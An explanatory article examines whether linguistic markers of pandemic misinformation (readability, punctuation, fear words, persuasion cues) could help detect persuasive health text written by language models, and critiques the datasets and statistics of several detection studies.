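# Using the language markers of pandemic misinformation to detect persuasive health text written by AI

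## What a detector looks for and how its results are measured

During the COVID-19 pandemic, false and misleading claims about the virus, its treatments and its vaccines spread widely on social media. Researchers compared these messages with reliable ones and found that they differed in style as well as fact. For example, *Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2025) proposes using readability, rhetorical devices and fear-related or persuasive words to help detect misinformation. Measurable properties of language like these, which differ between two kinds of text, are called markers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made it easy to produce health messages, honest or not. If the markers of pandemic misinformation also appear in what these models write, they might help detect machine-written text that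 aims to persuade people about their health.

Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads on purpose.

### One post, three questions

Consider an invented post:

> Doctors are begging parents to act NOW! Many children in our town caught measles after missing the vaccine. Don't wait! Book today.

The wording of the post shows that it uses techniques of persuasion, because it contains a command to hurry, an appeal to the authority of doctors and a mention of danger to children. The wording does not establish whether the post is false or whether a machine wrote it.

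Truth and authorship depend on facts outside the text. If measles did spread in the town, the post is true, whether a worried parent typed it or a clinic had a language model draft it. If nobody there caught measles, the post is false, whether it came from a parent who believed a rumour or from a model used by somebody running fake accounts. The same 22 words appear in all four cases. Persuasion also varies separately. "The town recorded six measles cases in March" could be true or false and come from a person or a machine, but it hardly urges anyone to do anything.

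Each question has its own kind of detector. A veracity detector tries to separate false or misleading text from reliable text, an authorship detector tries to separate machine-written text from human-written text, and a persuasion detector tries to find persuasive techniques, whether the text is true or false. Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems*, define an authorship detector as a function that returns 1 for machine-written text and 0 for human-written text. They point out that a 1 gives no insight into misuse or malicious intent. A second function could return 1 for malice, but they think this is too ambitious for now because judging intent from text is subjective. Persuasion is easier to detect than malice because the techniques appear in the text, but it is a much weaker reason to take a text down, since acceptable messages such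 as the clinic's reminder are also persuasive.

No program that reads only the words could sort the four measles cases. A detector has to exploit averages: if false posts contain more capitals than true ones, then capitals raise the odds that a post is false. To use pandemic markers in this way against machine-written persuasion, one has to accept a chain of claims:

1. Human-written pandemic misinformation has markers that set it apart from reliable text.
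2. Misinformation written by a language model has those markers too, or enough of them.
3. So does persuasive health text written by a model, even when every statement in it is true.
4. A detector built on the markers keeps working against an adaptive generator, meaning a language model, or a person using one, that changes its output in response to what detectors look for.

Any of these could hold while the next one fails. (For authorship there is even a theoretical limit, which Kumarage and colleagues mention: against a model that imitates people well enough, the best possible detector does little better than guessing.)

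### The families of markers

Most markers belong to one of seven families. The measles post has something to show for each.

| Family | What a program or a person looks for | In the measles post |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Length of sentences and words, which a formula combines into a score | 5.5 words per sentence |
| Punctuation and capitals | Exclamation marks, question marks, words in capitals | Two exclamation marks, one word in capitals |
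| Emotion | Words from a list for fear, anger and so on | "begging", if the list includes it |
| Lexical variety | Different words divided by total words | 22 out of 22, or 1.0 |
| Cohesion | Connecting words and references that tie statements together | "after", and little else |
| Grammar | Pronouns, parts of speech, sentence structure | Two commands that begin new sentences, one "our" |
| Persuasion techniques | Appeals to fear, authority or urgency | All three |

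A program can fill in most of this table by counting. Identifying persuasion techniques usually takes a judgement by a person, or by a model trained on people's judgements, although researchers sometimes use word lists instead. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation*, measure urgency as the share of a post's words that are "now", "urgent", "act" or "immediately". The measles post has two of these in 22 words, about 9%. "Don't wait" and "today" don't count because they are not on the list, while the neutral sentence "Parliament will now debate the act" scores 33%. The post's perfect 1.0 for lexical variety also means little, because very short texts rarely repeat a word. The 2026 paper warns that this measure runs higher for shorter posts.

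A more serious difficulty is that one marker can point to several targets at once. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, review earlier findings that misleading text has a narrower vocabulary than reliable text and a more informal, sensational and negative tone. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies of how machine-written text differs from human writing. They also found a narrower vocabulary, in nearly all the studies that measured it, but a more formal and impersonal tone, with hardly any rude or aggressive expressions. So a narrow vocabulary might mean that a text is false or that a machine wrote it, and a detector that has learned to associate falsehood with sensational language could miss a calmly worded falsehood from a model. The survey covers a rather narrow range of machine writing,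 though. Forty of the 44 studies looked at English, 25 used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and only nine tried more than one wording of the prompt.

One way to separate the markers of misinformation from the general marks of machine writing is to compare texts written by the same model. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared misinformation with neutral text on the same five topics, using two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. The misinformation contained vague quantities ("many residents"), unnamed groups ("local officials") and loose references to time ("in recent months"). Across the topics, these phrases appeared between 0.90 and 1.68 times per paragraph, and the neutral texts had none. This is decent evidence that some markers of falsehood can exist in a model's output apart from the general marks of machine writing, but weaker evidence that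 they would be useful outside the experiment. Each comparison used only 18 to 20 neutral texts and 27 to 34 false ones, and the two sets of instructions may have produced different genres as well as different degrees of truth. Accurate text can also contain these phrases. Honest local newspapers often mention "local officials", and the measles post, which may be true, mentions "many children".

### Why lying and persuading might leave traces

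Psychologists predicted language markers of lying long before the pandemic. In *Lying Words*, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003) reasoned that liars want distance from their statements, so they should say "I" and "my" less often. Liars may also feel guilty, which should lead them to use more words for negative emotion. Inventing a story takes mental effort, so false stories should be simpler, with more verbs of motion such as "walk" and fewer "exclusive" words such as "but", "except" and "without", which separate what happened from what did not.

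They tested this on 568 written or transcribed statements by 287 students, who lied or told the truth about their views on abortion, their feelings about friends or a staged theft. For each of five studies, the researchers built an equation from the other four and tested it on the one left out. In the three abortion studies, it classified 59%, 59% and 67% of the statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 53% for the study about friends and 48% for the one about the theft, no better than guessing. The change of topic was enough to cause what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, where the texts a detector is used on differ from those used to build it.

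Later work gave the theory only weak support. *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, by Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, pooled 79 cues from 44 studies and found the predicted signs of mental effort, negative emotion and distance, but the overall effect was small. The direction of some cues also depends on the setting. Liars in *Lying Words* used fewer words such as "she" and "they", whereas liars in the 242 online chats analysed in *On lying and being lied to* used more pronouns referring to other people.

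Even a strong effect would only partly carry over to health misinformation, because this theory is about liars. Someone who sincerely believes that a vaccine is dangerous has no guilt to reveal and no story to invent. There is also little reason to expect human guilt or limited attention to shape a language model's output. Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues write in *I Slept Like a Baby* that human liars use their knowledge and experience to deceive, while a model's text mirrors the mostly human writing in its training data. A model might still imitate the style of human misinformation, but the markers would then depend on what it imitates, and a different request could remove them.

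Theories of persuasion give another reason to expect markers, which applies even when the writer is not lying. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out the most influential theory in this field. "Elaboration" is careful thought about the information that bears on an issue. People who are willing and able to think this way judge a message by its arguments, which is called the central route to persuasion. People who lack the time, interest or knowledge rely on simple cues, such as an attractive or expert speaker, which is called the peripheral route. The less carefully people think, the more these cues matter. Attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better.

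*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, describes an experiment that shows the pattern. Students saw a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments for a product, endorsed by sports celebrities or by ordinary people. The experimenters gave some students a reason to care about the product. The quality of the arguments influenced those students more, and the endorser influenced the rest more.

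Petty and Cacioppo say that the peripheral route is attractive when only weak arguments are available. False health claims probably often lack good arguments, so we might expect the people who write them to rely on cues such as capitals, urgency and fear, which are visible in the text. Sikosana and colleagues build on this in their 2026 paper, treating five markers as signs of the central route (reading grade, lexical variety, average sentiment, length and sentence length) and five as signs of the peripheral route (exclamation marks, question marks, capital letters, words in capitals and urgent words).

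Persuasive cues such as exclamation marks are weaker evidence of misinformation than they seem. In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a "strong" argument is one that produces favourable thoughts in the reader. It need not be true, and Petty and Cacioppo note that experimenters can make up the information they need for one. A writer who invents a convincing clinical trial is using the central route to spread a falsehood and doesn't need such cues. Honest health campaigns, meanwhile, have good reason to use them on people who are not paying attention.

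A program also probably cannot tell a cue from an argument by looking at the text, because the same text can be either, depending on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy. An older smoker who worries about health may weigh each reason as an argument, while a teenager who does not smoke may be briefly impressed by the number of reasons, which is then a cue. Sikosana and colleagues accept this limitation and call their markers proxies, not measurements of how people think. The theory therefore supports searching for persuasive technique, but it gives much less support to the idea that technique indicates falsehood.

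### From markers to a decision

A classifier is a program that combines markers into a score and compares the score with a threshold. The final equation in *Lying Words* is small enough to give almost whole. A program counts five kinds of words in a statement and expresses each count in standard deviations (a measure of spread) above or below the average. It then adds them up with these weights:

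score = 0.260 × first-person pronouns + 0.250 × third-person pronouns − 0.217 × negative emotion + 0.419 × exclusive words − 0.259 × motion verbs

A higher score means a statement is more likely to be true. A statement that is one standard deviation low on exclusive words, one high on negative emotion and average on the rest scores −0.419 − 0.217 = −0.636. If the equation's constant term is zero, the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) converts this to a probability of about 0.35 that the statement is true. With a threshold of 0.5, the program classifies it as a lie. With a threshold of 0.3, the program would classify it as true. Lowering the threshold makes the program mislabel fewer true statements as lies but miss more lies, and raising it does the reverse.

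Newer classifiers usually add a neural network that learns its own features from the words. The 2026 system of Sikosana and colleagues represents each post with 768 numbers from such a network and only 27 hand-built markers. They report that the markers improve the results. Still, a high score for a system like this mostly reflects the network, though readers can easily mistake it for a measure of how well the markers work.

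Newman and colleagues also published the counts needed to work out the usual measures of success. Among 400 statements about abortion, half of them lies, their equation caught 135 of the 200 lies and wrongly flagged 69 of the 200 true statements. (The figures flatter it somewhat, since the same statements had helped to set the weights.)

- Recall is the share of targets that the detector finds: 135 ÷ 200, or 67.5%.
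- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 135 ÷ (135 + 69), or 66%.
- The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.67, and a perfect detector would score 1.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector wrongly flags: 69 ÷ 200, or 34.5%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen target text a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target text. It needs no threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Sikosana and colleagues report an AUC of up to 0.9999 on one collection of COVID-19 posts, which means the detector ranks about one such pair in 10,000 in the wrong order. A figure that high deserves some suspicion, because truth is hard to judge from wording and near-perfect ranking can come from a dataset artefact, a difference between the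 target and non-target texts caused by how they were gathered or cleaned.

### When the target is rare

Test collections often contain similar numbers of targets and harmless texts, but a social media feed probably does not. The base rate is the share of all screened texts that are actually targets. Suppose a platform screens 1,000,000 posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are targets. Its detector finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts, which would be a good result in most of this literature.

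| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 flags, 9,000 are right, or about 15%, and the rest are on harmless posts. The detector's error rates have not changed, but with 99 harmless posts for every target, even a small false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. For even half of the flags to be right while the detector still finds 90% of the targets, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.9%. With the error rates from *Lying Words*, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

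F1 also changes with the base rate. This detector would score 0.92 on a test set with equal numbers of targets and harmless posts, but it scores 0.26 on the million posts. AUC is the same in both settings, as long as the texts are of the same kind, so it doesn't reveal the many false alarms. A published F1 or AUC is therefore of little help in judging practical use unless it is reported with the false-positive rate and a realistic base rate.

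The false-positive rate also depends on whether a detector is tested for finding AI-written text or false claims. An authorship detector that flags the clinic's AI-drafted measles reminder is correct, but a moderator looking for false claims about vaccines would count the same flag as a false positive.

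## A comparison of COVID-19 and monkeypox posts that reported markers of misinformation

Using pandemic markers to detect machine-written text only makes sense if pandemic misinformation written by people has markers. In their 2025 study, Sikosana and colleagues measured the style of 24,075 posts about COVID-19 and monkeypox (now usually called mpox) and concluded that it does. They reported that false COVID-19 posts were much harder to read than the others, contained more words of fear and almost never used an exclamation mark. These findings are based on counts that other people can check, and a check reveals serious problems with the data.

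### Three collections and what the authors counted

The authors took their posts from three public collections, which they describe as follows:

- **False narratives:** 7,588 COVID-19 posts from January 2020 to December 2021 that fact-checking organisations had found to be false.
- **Constraint:** 10,700 posts from 2020, mostly from Twitter, with a mixture of facts, opinions and general talk about COVID-19. The name comes from a contest in which research teams built detectors for the same data.
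- **Monkeypox:** 5,787 posts from several platforms about the outbreak of 2022, dating from May to September of that year.

A program removed web links, HTML tags, hashtags and user mentions, tidied the spacing and dropped any post with fewer than three words left. It then calculated two readability scores for each post. Flesch Reading Ease normally runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier text. The Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The program also counted exclamation marks, question marks and eight words that the authors regard as persuasive or fearful: "urgent", "emergency", "fear", "panic", "alarming", "crisis", "warning" and "disaster".

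Most of the comparisons use the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the posts together and checks whether the ranks in one collection are higher than expected by chance. Dunn's test then compares the collections in pairs. Posts had similar average lengths in each collection (217, 199 and 226 characters), so the authors conclude that length does not explain the differences in style.

| Average | False narratives | Constraint | Monkeypox |
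|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 11.05 | 43.88 | 55.73 |
| Grade level | 15.52 | 11.12 | 8.90 |
| Exclamation marks per post | 0.009 | 0.056 | 0.120 |
| Question marks per post | 0.140 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Fear words per post | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The false narratives had a university reading level, the Constraint posts a high-school level and the monkeypox posts a level near the end of middle school. The false narratives averaged one exclamation mark per 111 texts, the Constraint posts one per 18 and the monkeypox posts one per 8. Nearly all comparisons between pairs of datasets showed differences at p < 0.001. The exceptions were question marks in the false narratives and monkeypox posts (p = 0.068), and fear words in the Constraint and monkeypox posts, which showed no difference.

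With 24,075 posts, though, even a slight difference is statistically significant in such a test. Dividing the Kruskal–Wallis statistic by the number of posts minus one gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in ranks associated with the collection a post came from. That share is about 25% for grade level, which is substantial, but under 2% for fear words.

The table above gives the fear-word averages as counts per post, although the paper presents them as rates per word, because the reported standard deviations are too large for rates. A rate per word lies between 0 and 1, and any such quantity with a mean of 0.077 has a standard deviation of at most √(0.077 × 0.923), or about 0.27. The paper reports 0.323, and its standard deviations for the other two collections are also impossibly large. All three figures make sense as counts per post. The change of unit hardly affects the ratio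 between the collections, but it greatly changes how common the words are. A typical post would contain two or more of them if the average were 0.077 per word, whereas an average of 0.077 per post means that at least 92% of the false narratives contain none. A detector that flagged every post with one of the eight words would find at most 7.7% of the false narratives, and it might wrongly flag up to 3.1% of the other posts.

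### Difficult prose and quiet fear

A false health claim might be more convincing if it sounds like a medical journal, since many readers have learned to distrust posts full of capitals and exclamation marks. Sikosana and colleagues suggest that technical terms could make the writer seem expert, that hard sentences could use up the attention readers need to notice missing evidence, and that resembling scientific writing may lend the claim some of the authority of science. In the elaboration likelihood model, readers who cannot follow an argument rely on cues instead, and apparent expertise is a strong cue.

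The fear words are consistent with the same explanation. The authors call the combination of emotional words and restrained punctuation "covert emotionality". A post can mention panic and disaster in the tone of a news report, so it frightens readers without looking sensational enough to put them on guard.

This theory is attractive because one motive, the wish to look credible, would explain the difficult wording, the fear words and the missing exclamation marks. *The Discussions of Monkeypox Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) also cites some outside support, an experiment in which people trusted information more when the text was harder to read, whether or not the information was correct.

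However, the evidence supports the theory only if the 7,588 posts are false, most posts in the other collections are not, and the wording comes from the people who spread the claims.

### How many of the posts were false?

For the false narratives, the study cites the *Covid-19 Fake News Infodemic Research Dataset (CoVID19-FNIR Dataset)* (Saenz, Kalathur Gopal and Shukla, 2021). Its makers describe one file of fake news that they scraped from Poynter, an American journalism institute that runs a database of fact-checks, and another of true news from the verified Twitter accounts of news publishers.

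Sikosana, Ajao and Maudsley-Barton had used this dataset before their 2025 study, to train the detectors in *A Comparative Study of Hybrid Models in Health Misinformation Text Classification* (2024). They described it then as 7,588 items, 49.99% true and 50.01% fake, which works out to 3,793 true items and 3,795 fake ones. The number of "false narratives" in the 2025 study therefore equals the total number of items in the dataset, including the true ones.

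The dates don't match either. Saenz and colleagues collected their items between February and June 2020 and last updated the dataset's page in July 2021, so the dataset cannot contain posts from as late as December 2021.

The number 7,588 is therefore the size of a dataset in which half the posts are true. The natural inference is that the study measured both halves and called every post false, but it may have measured only the fake file and copied the total from a description of the dataset. Two details fit this second possibility. The sizes given for all three collections are the full published sizes, although the study reports dropping very short posts, so they may not be counts of what was analysed. The three posts quoted from the collection are also all false claims. The journal version of the study calls all 7,588 posts false and doesn't discuss the matter. The study's code is on Zenodo,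 an open research archive, and running it on each file separately should show which posts produce an average reading ease of 11.

The comparison posts have a similar problem, and here the facts are clearer. Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting an Infodemic*, who built the Constraint dataset, labelled 5,600 of its posts real and 5,100 fake. The real ones are tweets from 14 official and verified sources, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The fake ones come from social media and fact-checking websites. This is not a sample of general talk about COVID-19, and it is certainly not the "factual COVID-19 content" that the 2025 study calls it at one point. (The lengths are odd as well. Patwa and colleagues give an average of 183 characters per post, while the 2025 study gives 199 after a cleaning step that should have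 made posts shorter.)

If the study measured both halves of the false-narratives dataset, it compared a collection that is 50.0% false with one that is 47.7% false. That difference of about two percentage points is too small to explain a 33-point difference in reading ease.

The theory is doubtful even if they measured only the fake half. Suppose that false COVID-19 posts everywhere have an average reading ease of about 11. Nearly half of the Constraint posts are false, so the real ones would need an average of about 74 to bring the whole collection up to 43.88. Announcements from the WHO and the CDC would then be much easier to read than ordinary tweets about monkeypox, which average 56, and that is hard to believe. More likely by far, the false posts in Constraint are much easier to read than those in the other dataset, and the score of 11 depends heavily on how that dataset was created.

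The monkeypox posts are mostly harmless, but they are a narrower sample than the study suggests. *Epidemiological models in health misinformation propagation of Mpox conversations* (Duruaku, Agboola and Ajao, 2026) describes the same 5,787 posts. (Ajao is also an author of the 2025 study.) All of them are tweets from 7 to 13 July 2022, and the great majority are from 9 July. The person who compiled them labelled each one by hand, and about 6%, or some 356 tweets, count as misinformation. Sikosana and colleagues suggest that monkeypox posts were easier to read because health authorities had learned from COVID-19 to write more clearly. Tweets mostly from one day, written by anybody who mentioned the disease, are very weak evidence for that.

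All three datasets had labels for individual posts, so the authors could have compared false posts with true ones within each dataset, where the sources and dates are at least more similar. They compared whole datasets instead, so any difference in platform, period or collection method could look like a marker of misinformation.

A smaller part of the study has a similar weakness. The study quotes "high-engagement" posts from each collection to show what attracted readers, defining engagement as likes plus retweets. It lists engagement counts for Constraint and monkeypox but not for the false narratives, so it is unclear how those examples were chosen. The Constraint counts are doubtful too. *Combating the infodemic* (Biradar, Saumya and Chauhan, 2022) uses the same dataset and describes only two fields, the tweet and its label. The first sample it prints, a tweet about the CDC's count of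 99,031 deaths, is also the first "high-engagement" example in the 2025 study. The examples may just come from the top of each file.

### Whose wording is it?

The fake items may not be in the words of the people who spread the claims. By late March 2020, Poynter's database held more than 1,500 fact-checks from 61 countries (Poynter, 2020). Many of the original claims must have been in languages other than English, and many were pictures or videos, so an English sentence about such a claim is probably a fact-checker's summary.

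The quoted examples look like summaries. One is "Tencent revealed the real number of deaths." According to The Quint's *Doctored Screenshots Claim China's Coronavirus Deaths Over 24,000*, people spread this rumour about the Chinese technology company by sharing screenshots with a huge death toll. Another begins "This video shows workmen uncovering", which is how someone would describe a post containing a video. An even clearer case among the Constraint dataset's fake items is "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19", because nobody trying to pass off the scene as real would have mentioned the TV series.

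Sikosana and colleagues interpreted the plain, factual tone of their examples as a technique for making false claims credible. If fact-checkers wrote the sentences, the tone comes from them. This would also explain the lack of exclamation marks without covert emotionality, because fact-checkers summarise claims soberly, and the news publishers who wrote the true half of the dataset seldom use exclamation marks either. Anybody could have written the monkeypox tweets. The fear words also have an ordinary explanation, since journalists covering the spring of 2020 had good reason to write "crisis" and "panic".

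The same doubt applies to detectors trained on this dataset. Sikosana and colleagues (2024) report that several neural networks scored above 98% on every measure they used. Those networks had to tell one-line summaries of claims from publishers' tweets, and only the tweets originally contained links. A program could do very well by learning the habits of two groups of journalists, without learning how false posts differ from true ones. Its high score would then be an artefact of the dataset and would not carry over to posts that users wrote themselves.

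### What the readability scores measure

Readability produced the largest difference in the study, so it deserves a closer look. The two formulas, as *The Discussions of Monkeypox Misinformation on Social Media* gives them, are:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Both depend only on average sentence length and average word length. These averages are fairly stable in a long document, but a single word can change them a lot in a short post.

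Take one of the study's own examples of misinformation, "Taking chlorine dioxide helps fight coronavirus". (The claim is false, and chlorine dioxide is a bleach.) The sentence has 6 words and 14 syllables, so its reading ease is 206.835 − 1.015 × 6 − 84.6 × 14 ÷ 6, which is about 3. That counts as "very difficult", although most adults would understand the sentence at once. Small changes to it have large effects:

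| Sentence | Syllables | Reading ease | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking chlorine dioxide helps fight coronavirus | 14 | 3 | 14.3 |
| Taking chlorine dioxide won't fight coronavirus | 14 | 3 | 14.3 |
| Taking chlorine dioxide helps fight COVID | 11 | 46 | 8.4 |
| Eating garlic helps fight the flu | 8 | 88 | 2.5 |

Changing "helps" to "won't" makes the false claim true but doesn't change either score. Replacing "coronavirus" with "COVID" adds 42 points, more than the difference between the false narratives and the Constraint posts, without changing the meaning. None of these sentences imitates scientific writing. The difficult ones contain the names of a chemical and a virus, and a health warning about the chemical would have to include the same words.

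Punctuation can matter just as much. Consider an invented post:

> The health department reported seventy new cases of the virus on Saturday. Most of the patients are recovering at home with only mild symptoms. Please wash your hands regularly and keep your distance in crowded places.

This post has 36 words, 58 syllables and 3 sentences, so its reading ease is about 58 and its grade level about 8. If a cleaning program deletes the full stops after "Saturday" and "symptoms", the formulas treat the post as one sentence. Reading ease then falls to 34 and the grade level rises to more than 17, although the words are the same.

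That is a real worry here, because Saenz and colleagues say that they removed "special characters and non-vital information" from their dataset. If those characters included full stops, the cleaning alone could have made the posts look difficult. The published averages allow a test. Each formula is a weighted sum of the same two quantities, so the average reading ease and the average grade level of a collection form two equations with two unknowns. Solving them gives:

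| | Words per sentence | Syllables per word |
|---|---|---|
| False narratives | 15.3 | 2.13 |
| Constraint | 16.0 | 1.73 |
| Monkeypox | 13.7 | 1.62 |

Missing full stops cannot explain the gap in readability between the false narratives and the Constraint posts. The false narratives have slightly shorter sentences, so the whole difference comes from their longer words. Sentence length takes only about 15.5 points off their reading ease. Even if restoring lost full stops removed that entire penalty, their score would rise only to about 27, still far below 43.88.

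Removing special characters could still have made the words longer. The authors' program presumably recognised hashtags by the # sign and links by their punctuation. If Saenz and colleagues had already deleted those characters, the program would have left the rest of each hashtag or link in the text as one long "word". The Constraint posts still had their # signs, so the program could remove their hashtags completely. One of these hashtags, #IndiaFightsCorona, has seven syllables. Without its # sign, it would lower the reading ease of a typical 30-word post by about 14 points, and two such leftovers per post would account for most of the gap. This is only a possibility, because some special characters were not removed. Question marks survived in the false narratives, and so did the hyphen in "bat-infested" in one of the quoted examples. Looking at the files would quickly show whether such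 leftovers are common.

Ordinary vocabulary probably also contributed. Patwa and colleagues found that, excluding very common words such as "the", "coronavirus" was the most frequent word in the Constraint dataset's fake posts. In the real posts, the most frequent word was "covid19", and "coronavirus" was not in the top ten. A collection from the first months of the pandemic that included many summaries of rumours could easily contain many uses of "coronavirus", which has five syllables. Summaries and headlines also tend to leave out short words such as "the" and "is", which raises the average word length.

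The false narratives also seem less uniform when measured by grade level, which varies more among them than in either of the other collections, with a standard deviation of 5.47 against 4.65 and 3.98. The authors based their conclusion that false posts were consistently complex on reading-ease scores, which do vary less than in the other collections.

### What remains of the markers

Sikosana and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They averaged over whole periods, which hides any change between, for example, the first lockdowns and the arrival of vaccines. The Flesch formulas measure only the surface of a text, and a list of eight words misses most emotional language, including humour, irony and moral outrage. They warn that the datasets differ in platform, date and collection method, so the patterns may reflect "both genuine stylistic differences and dataset construction effects".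 They also accept that some topics, such as conspiracies about government policy, may need complicated language whatever the writer's motives, and that their results cannot show whether style helps misinformation to spread. They do not list the true half of the false-narratives dataset or the fake half of Constraint as limitations, though these weaken the comparison more than any of the limitations they do list.

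*The Discussions of Monkeypox Misinformation on Social Media* gives a little independent support to the 2025 study's finding that misinformation had longer words. It used a classifier to sort 1.4 million monkeypox tweets and compared misinformation with accurate tweets from the same platform and months. The misinformation was slightly harder to read by one formula (a reading ease of 61.6 against 66.3) and slightly easier by the other (a grade level of 7.25 against 7.54). Solving the equations as before shows why the formulas disagree. The misinformation had longer words, with 1.59 syllables on average against 1.49, but shorter sentences. The difference in word length is only a quarter as large as in the 2025 study, and some of it may come from the classifier, which sorted the tweets by their wording.

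A difference that small would be of little use for judging single posts. The 2025 study still suggests that detection systems could flag unusually complex content, but this would be a poor rule for health messages because it would often flag official advice and accurate summaries of clinical trials written by language models. The study itself cites an analysis of 432 public-health documents about COVID-19 that found an average reading grade level of 11.4, well above the recommended eighth grade.

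The study therefore gives very weak support to the claim that pandemic misinformation has its own markers. It shows that three datasets differ in style. A program could probably learn to guess which dataset a post came from, but that would not establish whether the post was true. Covert emotionality is still worth testing, because calm, technical and quietly frightening misinformation would be hard to catch and easy for a language model to write. A fair test would need true and false posts in their original wording, from the same platform and weeks, all cleaned in the same way.

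## COVID-19 markers tested across several tweet datasets

In *Dataset-Specific Linguistic Correlates of COVID-19 Misinformation on X/Twitter*, To and Chun (2026) pooled tweets from four public datasets (COVID Rumor, CoAID, TruthSeeker and Constraint) and used the label on each tweet, which gave them 22,424 fake tweets and 5,415 non-fake ones. Sikosana and colleagues (2025) had compared whole datasets, treating Constraint as a single group although it mixes true and false posts. To and Chun also gathered 25,181 tweets about COVID-19 from 12 official accounts run by public health bodies and other institutions. They then measured how well features of the language separate the fake tweets from the official ones and from the non-fake ones.

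### One question per tweet

To and Chun ranked the features with decision stumps, which are among the simplest classifiers. A decision stump sorts every text by a single test on one feature.

Suppose that five official tweets have 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2 paragraphs, and five fake ones have 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The program tries each possible cut-off. If it labels every tweet with at least two paragraphs official, it gets four tweets right in each group, an accuracy of 80%. If the cut-off is three paragraphs, it gets all five fake tweets right but only two of the official ones, an accuracy of 70%. It therefore keeps the two-paragraph cut-off. The resulting rule is easy to understand and shows how well one marker can classify tweets on its own.

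To and Chun also gave all the features together to three larger classifiers. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, while AdaBoost and LightGBM combine many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

| Accuracy | Fake against official | Fake against non-fake |
|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 0.77 (sentiment) | 0.67 (median word rank) |
| Second-best single feature | 0.75 (number of paragraphs) | 0.64 (arousal) |
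| Decision tree, all features | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| AdaBoost, all features | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| LightGBM, all features | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Sentiment is how positive or negative a tweet sounds, as rated by a neural network. Median word rank is the median of the content words' ranks by how common they are in English. Arousal is how exciting or agitating the words are, as opposed to calm.

The second column is hard to interpret because about 81% of the tweets in that comparison are fake. To and Chun balanced the classes by random oversampling, which repeats randomly chosen texts from the smaller class until both classes are the same size. If they also balanced the test tweets, guessing would score 0.50, and the stump's 0.67 would be better than chance. If the test tweets kept their original proportions, always answering "fake" would score about 0.81, higher than both the stump and the decision tree. The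 first column doesn't have this problem because its two groups are nearly equal in size.

### The choice of comparison group

Sentiment was the best marker for distinguishing fake tweets from tweets by official accounts. It was not among the top two markers for distinguishing them from non-fake tweets, so its score there was at most 0.64. Both comparisons used the same fake tweets, so only the tweets they were compared with differed.

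Public health agencies rarely write angrily in public. A detector trained with official accounts as its examples of reliable text might well flag a nurse who tweets, truthfully and furiously, that her ward has run out of masks. The 0.77 could largely reflect the difference between how institutions and everyone else write.

The number of paragraphs is an even clearer case. There is no obvious reason for a lie to have fewer paragraphs than the truth, but communications teams often have a house style, such as a line of news, a blank line, some advice, another blank line and a link. The marker could also be a dataset artefact. To and Chun collected the official tweets themselves but took the fake ones from files that other people had prepared. If any of those people had removed the line breaks, every tweet in the file would count as one paragraph. The number of sentences (0.69) and referential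 cohesion (0.73), two more of the strongest features, may partly repeat the same information. Referential cohesion measures how far sentences refer to the same things, and a one-sentence tweet has no earlier sentence to refer back to. Whichever explanation is right, anyone can imitate the layout by adding line breaks.

Work on cancer misinformation shows the same effect. Fridman (2025), in *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media*, looked for markers that ordinary users could notice, such as links, hashtags, numbers and words of certainty. The study compared 13,046 posts that promoted unproven treatments with two control groups. The markers were 60% accurate against 32,745 other posts from the same keyword searches and 77% accurate against 6,782 posts from cancer centres. A short list of the markers that had seemed most consistent was 50% accurate in the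 first comparison, which is no better than chance, and 73% accurate in the second.

Links explain much of this. They appeared in 53% of the misinformation, 60% of the similar posts and 97% of the cancer centres' posts. A decision stump that labels every post without a link as misinformation would detect 47% of the misinformation in either comparison, but it would wrongly flag 40% of the similar posts and only 3% of the cancer centres' posts. With equal numbers in each group, its accuracy would be about 53% in the first comparison and 72% in the second.

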